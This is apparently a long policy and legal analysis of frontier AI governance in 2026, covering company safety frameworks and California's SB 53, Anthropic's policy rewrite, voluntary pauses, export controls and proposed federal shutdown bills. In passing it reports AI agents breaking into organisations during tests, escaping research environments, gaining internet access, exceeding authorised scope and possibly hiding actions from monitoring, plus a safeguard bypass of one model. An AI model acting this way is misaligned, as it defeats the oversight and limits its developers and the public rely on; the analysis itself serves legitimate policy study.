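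A company may also have safety policies outside its SB 53 framework. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework, written to meet the act's requirements, and a better-known Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which it calls its "voluntary safety policy". Breaking a promise that appears only in the RSP would not violate the duty to comply with the framework, though a false statement about that promise might violate the rule on misleading statements. A company can therefore limit its legal exposure by putting its strongest promises in a voluntary document.

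### Moving the threshold

The company decides what its framework contains and can change it without government approval. After a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification, but the act sets no standard for the justification.

Suppose a company's framework requires strong protections against misuse for any model that scores at least 60% on a test of how much it can help with biological weapons. On 1 March a model scores 57% partway through training, and staff expect the finished version to pass 60%. On 10 March the company raises the threshold to 75% and publishes the change, saying that new research shows models below 75% give little practical help. The finished model scores 66% in April. The company reports the result and releases the model without the extra protections.

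The company has broken no rule, provided it had reasonable grounds for its explanation. It followed the framework in force when it released the model, and it published the change on time. If it had released the model first and raised the threshold the next day, it would have violated the act.

The company could even have waited until 9 April to publish the change. But if it had released the model before then, a transparency report that let readers assume the 60% threshold still applied could have been misleading.

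A framework must also describe how the company will update it. If the framework promises that the board will approve every change, the company has to get that approval. A company can use this rule to make its promises harder to drop, but the act does not require it to do so.

There is good reason to let a company change its safety promises, since tests go out of date and a company should be able to replace a bad one. But the company can then also lower its standards just when a model is about to fail them, and outsiders can only criticise the decision.

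### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic described its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge.

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. The federal government had moved slowly on safety. A single company probably could not achieve some of the strongest safeguards alone, such as a level of security against the most capable state hackers that the research organisation RAND considers "currently not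 possible".

The main reason was competition. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The company kept its existing safeguards and promised to publish Risk Reports every three to six months, covering its public models and some internal ones. It also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it says are not hard commitments.

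Anthropic still promises to delay development and release in two situations. In the first, every competitor with a "highly capable" model can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, and Anthropic has not yet matched their precautions. The second is a kind of capability jump in which Anthropic has, or is about to have, a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In the second situation, Anthropic would delay until it could make a strong safety argument or no longer believed it had a significant lead.

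The bar for the promise to apply is high. As of February, a model counted as highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. Anthropic itself judges whether its model qualifies and how far ahead it is. If a rival catches up, the promise lapses even though the model is as dangerous as before. A later version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* adds that the company would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too.

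In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research group GovAI, Williams and Freund argue that dropping the pledge makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking the pledge would have brought public scrutiny, whereas admitting a high risk in a report would attract less attention. They also worry that other companies will weaken their promises without becoming more transparent.

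But Williams and Freund doubt that Anthropic would ever have paused. A footnote in the old policy let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. The pledge also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold. Williams and Freund conclude that it is better to be honest about constraints than to retain a promise the company would not follow.

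The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, accused the company of abandoning many commitments, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, said he had been right to call the policy empty. An Anthropic employee, in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that the company had always been free to revise the policy, but concedes that people could easily have thought it was binding itself. That freedom is a fair answer to the charge that Anthropic broke its word, but it also means the original promise was weaker than it sounded.

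One change in the rewrite resembles the example of the moving threshold. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it was "becoming increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. If they had, the company would have had to explain in writing how it had reduced the risk of a model pursuing the wrong goals. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed that threshold and kept only a higher one. But Anthropic had concluded that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the old threshold, and it published a report on the model's sabotage risks anyway, so the timing alone does not show that it was avoiding a duty.

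SB 53 would not have prevented the rewrite even if the pledge had been in Anthropic's legal framework, because the company published the new version and its reasons on the same day. Anthropic had said that the act would stop companies from abandoning commitments "quietly", but they can still do so openly.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own safety framework and therefore California law. The dispute concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model OpenAI rated High for cybersecurity risk (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The group said this rating required safeguards against a model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before release.

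OpenAI answered that a model needs these safeguards only if it also has long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for extended periods. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the intent in the safety report released with the model. It had no definitive test of long-range autonomy, so it relied on substitute tests and staff judgment. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release, and that an earlier, weaker model had already topped benchmarks for working autonomously.

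SB 53 does not specify how courts should interpret a company's safety promise when its wording is unclear. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it, and doing the same here would encourage companies to write clearly. But judges also hesitate to penalise someone for breaking a rule with two reasonable meanings.

The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, so the complaint had no public outcome as of February. California sued OpenAI in November after a later event, the Hugging Face attack.

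### The pauses of 2026

Several times in 2026, companies slowed down without an order from any government.

| Step | What set it off | What ended it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August: paused training of models meant for release for two weeks, and held back its largest planned run for longer | The Hugging Face attack and concern about Astra's abilities | New isolation and monitoring; the largest run restarted on 28 August |
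| Anthropic, August: halted outside hacking tests and paused riskier training for several weeks | Followed its disclosure that models under test had broken into three organisations | Not known |
| OpenAI, 20 September: paused training and internal use of its most capable models | A research model gained limited internet access | Repairs and tighter network restrictions; training resumed on 1 October |
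| OpenAI, September: shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests | Not known |

Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the release had been shelved. Anthropic described its own steps in a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

OpenAI was under some legal pressure to pause in August, because continuing to develop Astra without the safeguards promised in its own framework could have violated SB 53 if Astra was Critical. The new safeguards also required more computing power on an ongoing basis. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing power the monitored models used, according to Profile's *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности*. A model running on 10,000 chips would therefore need roughly another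 2,000.

During the September pause, OpenAI had AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and ways to reach the internet, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. The company made repairs and resumed training after 11 days, so even a short pause was useful.

But OpenAI alone decided when to restart, and announced the decision on 23 October, more than three weeks later. The day before, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, said that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI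 resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

### Consumers, contracts and investors

Other laws can hold companies to their promises, even when SB 53 does not cover the company or the policy. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, can act against claims likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. Advertising a safety test that the company never runs would be a clear example.

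The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive claim, but it can obtain an order and seek penalties if the company breaks it. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 to settle charges that it had violated an earlier order about its privacy promises. On 30 September 2026 an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. The inquiry concerns AI safety, according to Axios, and does not by itself establish that anyone misled the public.

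States have similar laws. Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June, alleging among other things that they had marketed ChatGPT while concealing serious risks. The case concerns claims about a consumer product, not a frontier safety framework. The state is seeking up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). At that rate, a hundred violations would match the maximum penalty for a single violation of SB 53, so the total penalty depends heavily on how a court counts violations.

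Deception law works poorly against a company that publicly changes its mind. A promise about future conduct is deceptive if the company never meant to keep it or continues to advertise it after dropping it. Anthropic announced and explained its change.

A contract can stop a company from dropping a safety promise without the other party's consent. A hospital, for example, could require its AI supplier to keep certain safeguards for three years, and could sue or cancel if the supplier removed them. The public has no such contract, so people who relied on a published pledge, such as employees who took a job because of it, would struggle to enforce it if the company had reserved the right to revise it. Contracts can also weaken a safety promise, because SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency.

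Promises to investors may soon matter more. Anthropic and OpenAI both filed confidentially for stock market listings in the summer of 2026, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*. A company selling shares to the public must not mislead investors about important facts, and investors who lose money can sue without waiting for a regulator. Courts usually dismiss lawsuits over vaguely optimistic statements, so "We take safety seriously" carries little legal risk. A specific statement such as "we test every model before our staff use it" could be expensive if it is false.

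### Whether rivals may agree to slow down

A company that pauses alone does not break competition law, but an agreement between rivals to pause might, because the Sherman Act, the main US competition statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A joint slowdown could count as a deal to restrict output or slow innovation, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. The law firm finds that existing exceptions, such as the statute on joint research, offer only partial protection.

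Courts almost automatically treat a bare agreement to produce less as illegal. They are more lenient toward an ancillary restraint, a restriction that is a necessary part of some useful cooperation. David Lawrence, a former policy director at the Justice Department's antitrust division, thinks this doctrine protects agreements that prevent catastrophic risks. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge is more doubtful, because competition economists look at whether an agreement reduces output before they consider its purpose. He told Clubic that the companies would have been legally safer presenting their plan as joint work on safety procedures, with slower releases as a consequence.

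An older case supports his caution. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe structures. The Supreme Court held that the engineers could not justify the ban by claiming that competition itself was dangerous. AI companies that blame competition for unsafe models would be making a similar claim.

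The antitrust risk depends on what the companies agree to do. Sharing technical details of a newly discovered attack is fairly safe, since US authorities said in a 2014 policy statement that such sharing, if properly designed, is unlikely to raise competition concerns. Agreeing on a common safety test is riskier, because the test could keep smaller rivals out of the market. A promise by three companies not to train a larger model before next June would be the riskiest. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* notes that the 2014 statement does not necessarily settle questions about the pace of development or the timing of releases.

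Amodei has asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain safety conversations. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the company needed no waiver to discuss safety with Anthropic and Google and had already been doing so for weeks. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that AI companies have also asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

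The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, opposes an antitrust exemption for AI companies. In The Indian Express's *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, he says everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that want both an exemption and new regulations, because the combination could protect them from new competitors. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, suggested that existing law leaves enough room for safety work and offered to meet any developer with a concern. A company can also ask the department to review a planned collaboration and say whether it intends to challenge the plan.

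These officials are probably right about safety research and warnings. A slowdown is harder, because assurances from the Justice Department do not stop private lawsuits, and successful plaintiffs can recover three times their losses. Customers can sue without a regulator's permission, as they did in September when they sued four AI companies. Only a statute could reliably protect a joint pause from such claims, and it would need to limit the exemption to specified dangers, require government supervision and expire on a fixed date. Congress could also limit development directly, so that the companies would not need an agreement with one another.

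## Government powers to stop a model, and fines

The companies that paused in 2026 decided for themselves when to start again. A government that disagreed would need a legal power to overrule them. The European Commission has had one since August 2026. China's internet regulator can delay a public launch by not completing the filing. Britain's AI Security Institute has no such power, because it tests models only by agreement. In the United States, no statute on frontier AI lets an official halt a model because it is dangerous. When the US government wanted to restrict two models in June 2026, it used export controls.

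### Europe's route to a recall

The EU's AI Act gives the Commission a series of increasingly strong powers over the providers of general-purpose models, as Cornelißen (2026) explains in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*:

- **Article 91:** the Commission can demand documents and information.
- **Article 92:** it can evaluate the model, or have outside experts do so, and the company must give access.
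- **Article 93:** it can require the company to meet its duties, reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability in the EU, withdraw the model or recall it.

A restriction might keep one version or one function off the European market. A withdrawal stops further supply, and a recall also affects customers who already have the product. Withdrawal and recall differ little for a model that runs on the developer's own computers, since the developer can cut off everyone at once. A recall would achieve much less if the developer has published the model's weights, because the developer cannot delete other people's copies.

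The Commission normally holds a "structured dialogue" with the company before using Article 93. During these talks, the company can offer commitments, which the Commission can then make binding. This is a good way to settle a dispute about safeguards, but it would be too slow for an attack already under way.

On 11 September, in response to a question about OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. By then the EU's cybersecurity agency had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and was testing both, Cornelißen reports. In the spring, Commission officials had been unable to get access to Mythos. But by 4 December the inquiries into the two companies had not gone beyond requests for information.

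The power to restrict, withdraw or recall a model is also limited to the European market. A company could comply with a recall by leaving Europe and still sell the model everywhere else. If it had never released the model, it would argue that there was nothing to recall.

### What the American states can do

California's SB 53 gives the government no power to halt a model, even one that its developer has reported as dangerous. If a developer doesn't follow its own framework, the Attorney General can sue for a penalty, but probably only after the model has been released.

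A state can also ask a court for an injunction under other laws, as California did in its November lawsuit against OpenAI. The state would have to persuade a judge that the company had probably broken the law, and the judge would then decide what the company must change. New York will require large developers to register from January 2027, but a company can register no matter how dangerous its model is.

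### The export controls of June 2026

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, and the government learned of their report.

At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department barring access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone that night.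 The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the letter.

Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first time the US is known to have used export controls on a particular frontier model. US export rules cover technology as well as goods. Under the "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Lawfare explains that the Commerce Department can also impose a licence requirement immediately, without public consultation, by sending a company an "is informed" letter. According to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*, the letter to Anthropic relied on a section of the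 Export Control Reform Act of 2018 about emerging technologies.

Lawyers disagree about whether this was a proper use of the law. According to Lawfare, the legal basis is at least plausible on its face. An essay in the Harvard Law Review casts more doubt on it, because the letter required a licence for the models, but someone who types questions into a model receives only its answers. Anthropic complied and negotiated, so the question is still open.

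The evidence is hard to judge because the government did not publish the order or its reasons, as Just Security pointed out, and most of the technical account comes from Anthropic. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic admits that Fable found software flaws for the Amazon researchers and in one case showed how to exploit one. But it says that weaker models already on the market could find the same flaws, and that all eight models it tested could produce the same demonstration. If that is right, the bypass gave attackers almost nothing new. Anthropic still added a filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, but the filter also means that harmless requests from programmers are refused more often.

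Export law was poorly suited to this kind of safety problem. Its purpose is to keep valuable technology away from foreign governments and companies, so the directive restricted access by nationality. Under it, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 while a Canadian doctor could not. Foreign engineers at Anthropic would have lost access to the model whose safeguards needed repair. If the danger had been that the model might escape its developer's control, the directive would still have allowed American staff to keep using it internally.

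The letter also set no safety standard that Anthropic could meet to get its models back. There was no agreed way to measure how serious such a bypass was. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each bypass by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. With such a scale, the government could say in advance which score would justify a suspension.

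R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, such as crates with serial numbers. This is convincing for weights that anyone can download, but less so for a model that runs on its developer's servers. Under the June directive, Anthropic took such a model offline within hours. That speed is the directive's best feature, and a power designed for safety would need to work as quickly.

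### Five federal proposals

Several proposals in Washington would create such a power, but none is law. Two are House bills from 23 July 2026: the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, and the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating their own draft, and Anthropic has circulated another to members of Congress.

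| Proposal | Who decides | Trigger | Internal use | Courts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Secretary of Commerce | "Imminent catastrophic risk", with thresholds of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | Covered | Federal district court in Washington, normally only after a final order |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | An incident that has already happened, such as a loss of control, or unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage | Covered only if the company also offers the system to others | Federal appeals court in Washington |
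| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge in Washington, at the Commerce Department's request | A foreseeable, imminent risk with nearly the same thresholds as the FRONTIER Act | Covered | A judge decides from the start |
| Senate draft | The government; details under negotiation | A model that the government judges unsafe | The reported power concerns releases | The company can challenge the decision in federal court |
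| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Congress, through the ban itself | A list of abilities | Covered by a pause on advanced development | A company would have to challenge the statute |

The FRONTIER Act has the most detailed procedure. The Secretary of Commerce could issue a provisional order based on a preliminary judgment, normally after giving the company notice and a chance to fix the problem. If the danger was too imminent for that, the Secretary could issue the order first. The provisional order would lapse after 45 days at most. To continue beyond that, the Secretary would need to make a written finding and issue a final order, which would last 90 days and could be renewed only on a new finding.

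Suppose the Secretary serves a provisional order on 1 March. The company has until 11 March to ask for a hearing. If it asks on that day, the Secretary must hold the hearing, show adequate evidence for the order, and decide by 10 April. The provisional order expires on 15 April unless a final one replaces it. Until there is a final order, no court may review the provisional one, except on a claim that the law is unconstitutional. A company could therefore lose its main product for six weeks before a judge looked at the facts.

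An order would apply to any company that had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, whatever its revenue. A well-funded start-up with little revenue would therefore be covered, though it is exempt from California's heavier duties. The order would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so a company could not avoid a suspension by distilling the model into a smaller one. But the power would not cover an efficient model trained independently with less compute.

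The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the technical ability to shut their systems down, as California's vetoed SB 1047 would also have done. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to use that ability after a listed incident. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force while the Secretary reconsidered it. If the Secretary had not answered within five days, the request would count as denied. The company could then go to the appeals court.

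Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, but the bill might not have covered that attack. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that an incident counts only "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and that the bill covers systems offered to third parties. The attack began in a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. The government could argue that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, which OpenAI's agents had left, but this would not resolve the problem that the model was unreleased.

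A new model might also fall outside the bill because the company must have earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. If the phrase means the particular system, a model released in March could not qualify until the following January at the earliest, however large the jump in its abilities. If it means the company's large AI systems in general, and the company already earned that much from them, its new models could qualify at once. The bill requires the Secretary to update these definitions within 90 days of enactment, which would be a good time to settle the point. Lieu has also said the bill as written would not affect open-weight models, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu.

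Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department could suspend a model only if it persuaded a judge, and no other federal body could suspend one, CNA reported in October. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control. Amodei had listed a fourth danger, automated research that could accelerate the other three, in an essay written before the June directive and quoted in Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026). The draft's reported triggers don't include automated research, so a judge might be unable to act against a company whose model was rapidly building its own successor until one of the other dangers was close.

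Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that the Senate draft would let the government block releases and impose a duty of care, under which companies would have to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The senators had published no text by mid-September and were still arguing about who should run the safety tests.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is the only one of the five that would stop work before any official had examined a particular model. It would bar the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until the government had set up an agency to protect the public. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists some of the abilities by which the bill defines superintelligence: speeding up AI research, getting into secured systems without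 permission, and continuing to run when a human tries to shut the model down. Existing models have done the first two. The ban's scope would therefore depend heavily on whether a model had to meet every criterion.

### Whether the triggers are too high

The thresholds in the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft are close to California's definition of catastrophic risk, which California uses mainly to decide what companies must assess and disclose. A government that could act only at that level could not issue an order against a model that seemed likely to injure 40 people or do $900 million in damage.

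The imminence requirement is a larger problem after a capability jump. Tests can show that a model can break into well-protected systems, but they seldom show that someone is about to use it to do so. By the time an attack is clearly coming, criminals may have stolen the weights or the company may have published them, and an order against the developer will then do little good.

Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that no incident disclosed so far has caused more than $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. The draft requires a *risk* of such harm, so the government could act before any harm occurs, and the lack of past incidents does not by itself prove the threshold too high. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* adds that Anthropic, which wrote the draft, would be subject to it. That is a reason to read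 the draft closely, as is Anthropic's obvious motive for wanting a high threshold after recently losing two products to a government order.

The FRONTIER Act's bar may be lower than it looks. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material chance of disaster. A Secretary could argue that a model creating such a chance today already qualifies, even if nobody expects an attack this month. A company would answer that this reading makes the word "imminent" meaningless. Congress should clarify the definition before a court has to interpret it in an emergency.

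The bill also covers a model's help in making a cyber weapon, alongside chemical, biological and nuclear ones, if that help is not publicly available. California's definition omits cyber weapons. Under the bill, a model that advised human hackers could qualify even if people directed the attack.

The Kill Switch Act has much lower thresholds for harm, and some of its triggers, such as a model hiding its actions from a monitoring system, require no harm. But Homeland Security could use it only after something had gone wrong, so it could not act against a model that had alarming test results but had not yet been involved in an incident. A better trigger would combine the two approaches by allowing an order when a model has reached a published danger threshold and the company cannot show that its safeguards work. Officials would then not have to predict an attack before issuing an order.

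### The danger of political abuse

A government that can suspend a company's main product can use that power to punish the company. Under the FRONTIER Act, one member of the president's cabinet would make the decision, after consulting the department's new Under Secretary for AI Security, whom the cabinet member could overrule. For a company earning all of its $65 billion in annual revenue from the suspended model, a 45-day suspension would cost about $8 billion, so an administration could get a lot of cooperation just by mentioning the possibility.

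The government's treatment of Anthropic in 2026 gives this worry a real basis. Earlier in the year the government had tried to label the company a "supply chain risk", which Lawfare calls "legally dubious". It then issued the June directive without publishing its reasons. Anthropic promised the government more early access to its models, a share of its computing power for official research, and advance copies of its reports on misuse. Some of this continued earlier cooperation, and the promises may well be good for public safety. But the company made them while, or just after, the government was blocking its two best models.

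An official might also show favouritism by suspending one developer's model while ignoring an equally dangerous one from a friendly company. Court review of orders does not help with this, because the official has issued no order against the friendly company.

Amodei proposes requiring an outside assessment, limiting the power to named dangers and protecting against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Under Anthropic's draft, a judge would decide, which seems the best protection against misuse. This would be slower, since government lawyers would first have to assemble technical and possibly classified evidence, but judges sometimes issue temporary orders within hours, so the delay need not be long.

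The FRONTIER Act relies more on procedure. The Secretary would have to state the conditions for lifting an order, rescind it once the company met them, publish every final order and notify Congress within three days. Federal officials, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only under the act.

That last rule might not prevent what happened in June from happening again. It applies to restrictions based wholly or substantially on imminent catastrophic risk, so the Commerce Department could argue that the rule didn't apply if it said it was protecting American technology from foreign rivals. A company could ask a court to examine whether the stated reason was the real one, but the letter to Anthropic barely gave a reason.

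A reasonable compromise would let the Secretary act alone for a few days and then require a judge's approval. Six weeks without court review is hard to justify when the evidence may be as weak as Anthropic claims it was in June. Requiring a full trial before the Secretary could act would be worse if a model were attacking hospitals.

### What the fines amount to

Fines can make a company obey without anyone switching off a model, if they are large enough. Take a developer with revenue at a rate of $65 billion a year. It earns about $178 million a day, or $124,000 a minute, so SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million for a violation equals

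$1,000,000 ÷ $124,000 ≈ 8 minutes

of revenue. The EU's maximum for breaches of the duties on general-purpose models is 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If the company's turnover matched that yearly rate, 3% would be $1.95 billion.

| Rule | Status | Maximum | Equivalent at $65 billion a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Enacted law | $1 million per violation | 8 minutes of revenue |
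| EU AI Act, Article 101 | Enacted law | 3% of yearly turnover or €15 million | 11 days |
| FRONTIER Act, most duties | Pending bill | $1 million per violation per day | 8 minutes for each day |
| FRONTIER Act, defying an emergency order | Pending bill | $10 million per violation per day | 81 minutes for each day |
| AI Kill Switch Act, defying an order | Pending bill | $20 million per day | 2 hours 42 minutes for each day |

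The EU bases its maximum fine on the previous financial year's turnover, which helps fast-growing companies. If this developer's turnover was only $10 billion last year, the maximum is $300 million. For a start-up with no revenue, the maximum is the flat €15 million.

Whether a fine deters a company depends on how much the company gains by breaking the rule and how likely it is to be caught. If a new model will earn $20 million a day and skipping a promised test brings its release forward by ten days, the company gains $200 million. A single $1 million penalty would not deter it even if detection were certain. A fine of $1.95 billion would deter it if the chance of paying were above about 10%. This assumes the regulator would impose the full $1.95 billion, but regulators often impose much less than the maximum.

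Even if a California court found 80 violations and imposed the maximum penalty for each, the total would equal about 11 hours of this company's revenue. So SB 53's penalties probably matter most for the bad publicity and legal costs that come with them, at least for the biggest developers.

The EU can also fine a company for giving false, incomplete or misleading answers to a request for information, or for refusing access to a model. These fines matter because the Commission can hardly justify a recall without evidence, and the company holds most of it.

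Despite the size of the daily fines in the House bills, a model that earned more than $10 million a day would bring in more than the fine for defying a FRONTIER Act order. The bill therefore adds stronger measures. A court would have to order compliance once the government showed a violation, and anyone who wilfully broke an emergency order could face up to ten years in prison, which executives are likely to take more seriously than the fine.

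### Whether federal law should override the states

Congress can preempt state laws on frontier AI, which means displacing them with federal law, but a president cannot do so by executive order alone. The Senate rejected one attempt on 1 July 2025, when it voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill.

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 that December. In it, he directed a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and barred states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a federal broadband fund, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The order puts pressure on states, but companies must still obey California's law unless a court or Congress decides otherwise.

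The FRONTIER Act as introduced would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) named the California, New York and Illinois acts as examples of what the clause targeted. This suggests that the clause was meant to cover existing laws, although a company might have argued over the word "new".

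On 19 November Trahan released an outline that would make federal law a floor for state laws instead of a ceiling. It would override weaker state laws but let states keep or pass stricter ones. For example, if Congress required companies to report incidents within 15 days, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline, which a ceiling would have overridden. The federal deadline would override a state law that allowed 30 days.

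It is often harder than this to tell which law is stricter. The FRONTIER Act would count any loss of control over a frontier model as a reportable incident, while California counts it only if someone is killed or injured. If California's deadline turned out to be shorter than the federal one, its law would be stricter about timing but weaker about which incidents count. Congress could avoid years of lawsuits by having courts compare the laws requirement by requirement. Federal preemption would not weaken every rule. For example, the Hugging Face attack, which California officials said did not meet their reporting threshold, would probably have been reportable under the federal bill.

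The technology industry wants a single set of rules. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, including about $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast notes that the figure rests on the group's own assumptions. It also covers state AI laws in general, and the group counted 131 enacted in 2025 alone, so it is a poor guide to the cost of three similar laws on frontier models.

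A federal ceiling, which stops states from setting stricter rules, is easier to defend when the federal rules are strong. If Congress gave a regulator the power to inspect and stop models, a company could fairly object to answering to several states as well. But if Congress required little more than publication, a ceiling would mostly prevent states from doing better, and they could not quickly tighten their rules after a jump in capabilities. A federal floor would set a minimum and let states go further, although companies may still face the current patchwork of state rules.

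### What changes in January 2027

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November elections. They will hold at least 259 of 435 House seats and 56 of 100 Senate seats, Lau and colleagues report. Lieu will join the House leadership, and Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, will be a new member. Democratic committee chairs will be able to call hearings, demand documents and decide which bills move forward.

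Any bill that has not become law by 3 January will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Lieu wants Congress to pass his before then. Trahan may go ahead with her revised FRONTIER Act without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes by the end of November. Her new version would also require disclosure and audits of AI systems that help to build their successors. According to Crowell & Moring, Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill that would ban models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards exist, and would impose criminal penalties on company employees who deploy unauthorised systems.

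Trump will still be president. He opposes a slowdown and can veto a bill, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. If every member voted, Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate, so at least four Republicans would have to agree even if Trump were willing to sign. A modest bill with support from both parties is therefore much more likely to pass than a ban on superintelligence.

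The New York and Illinois laws take effect whatever Congress does. The Commerce Department also keeps its export-control powers, so it could send another developer a letter like the one Anthropic received in June.

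## Negligence, product liability and directors' duties

People harmed by a frontier model can sue its developer without a new statute or a regulator's help. They would usually claim negligence, which means causing harm by failing to take reasonable care. California's SB 53, whose findings mention developers' due care, leaves negligence law intact. But only the state's Attorney General, not victims, can seek the act's penalties.

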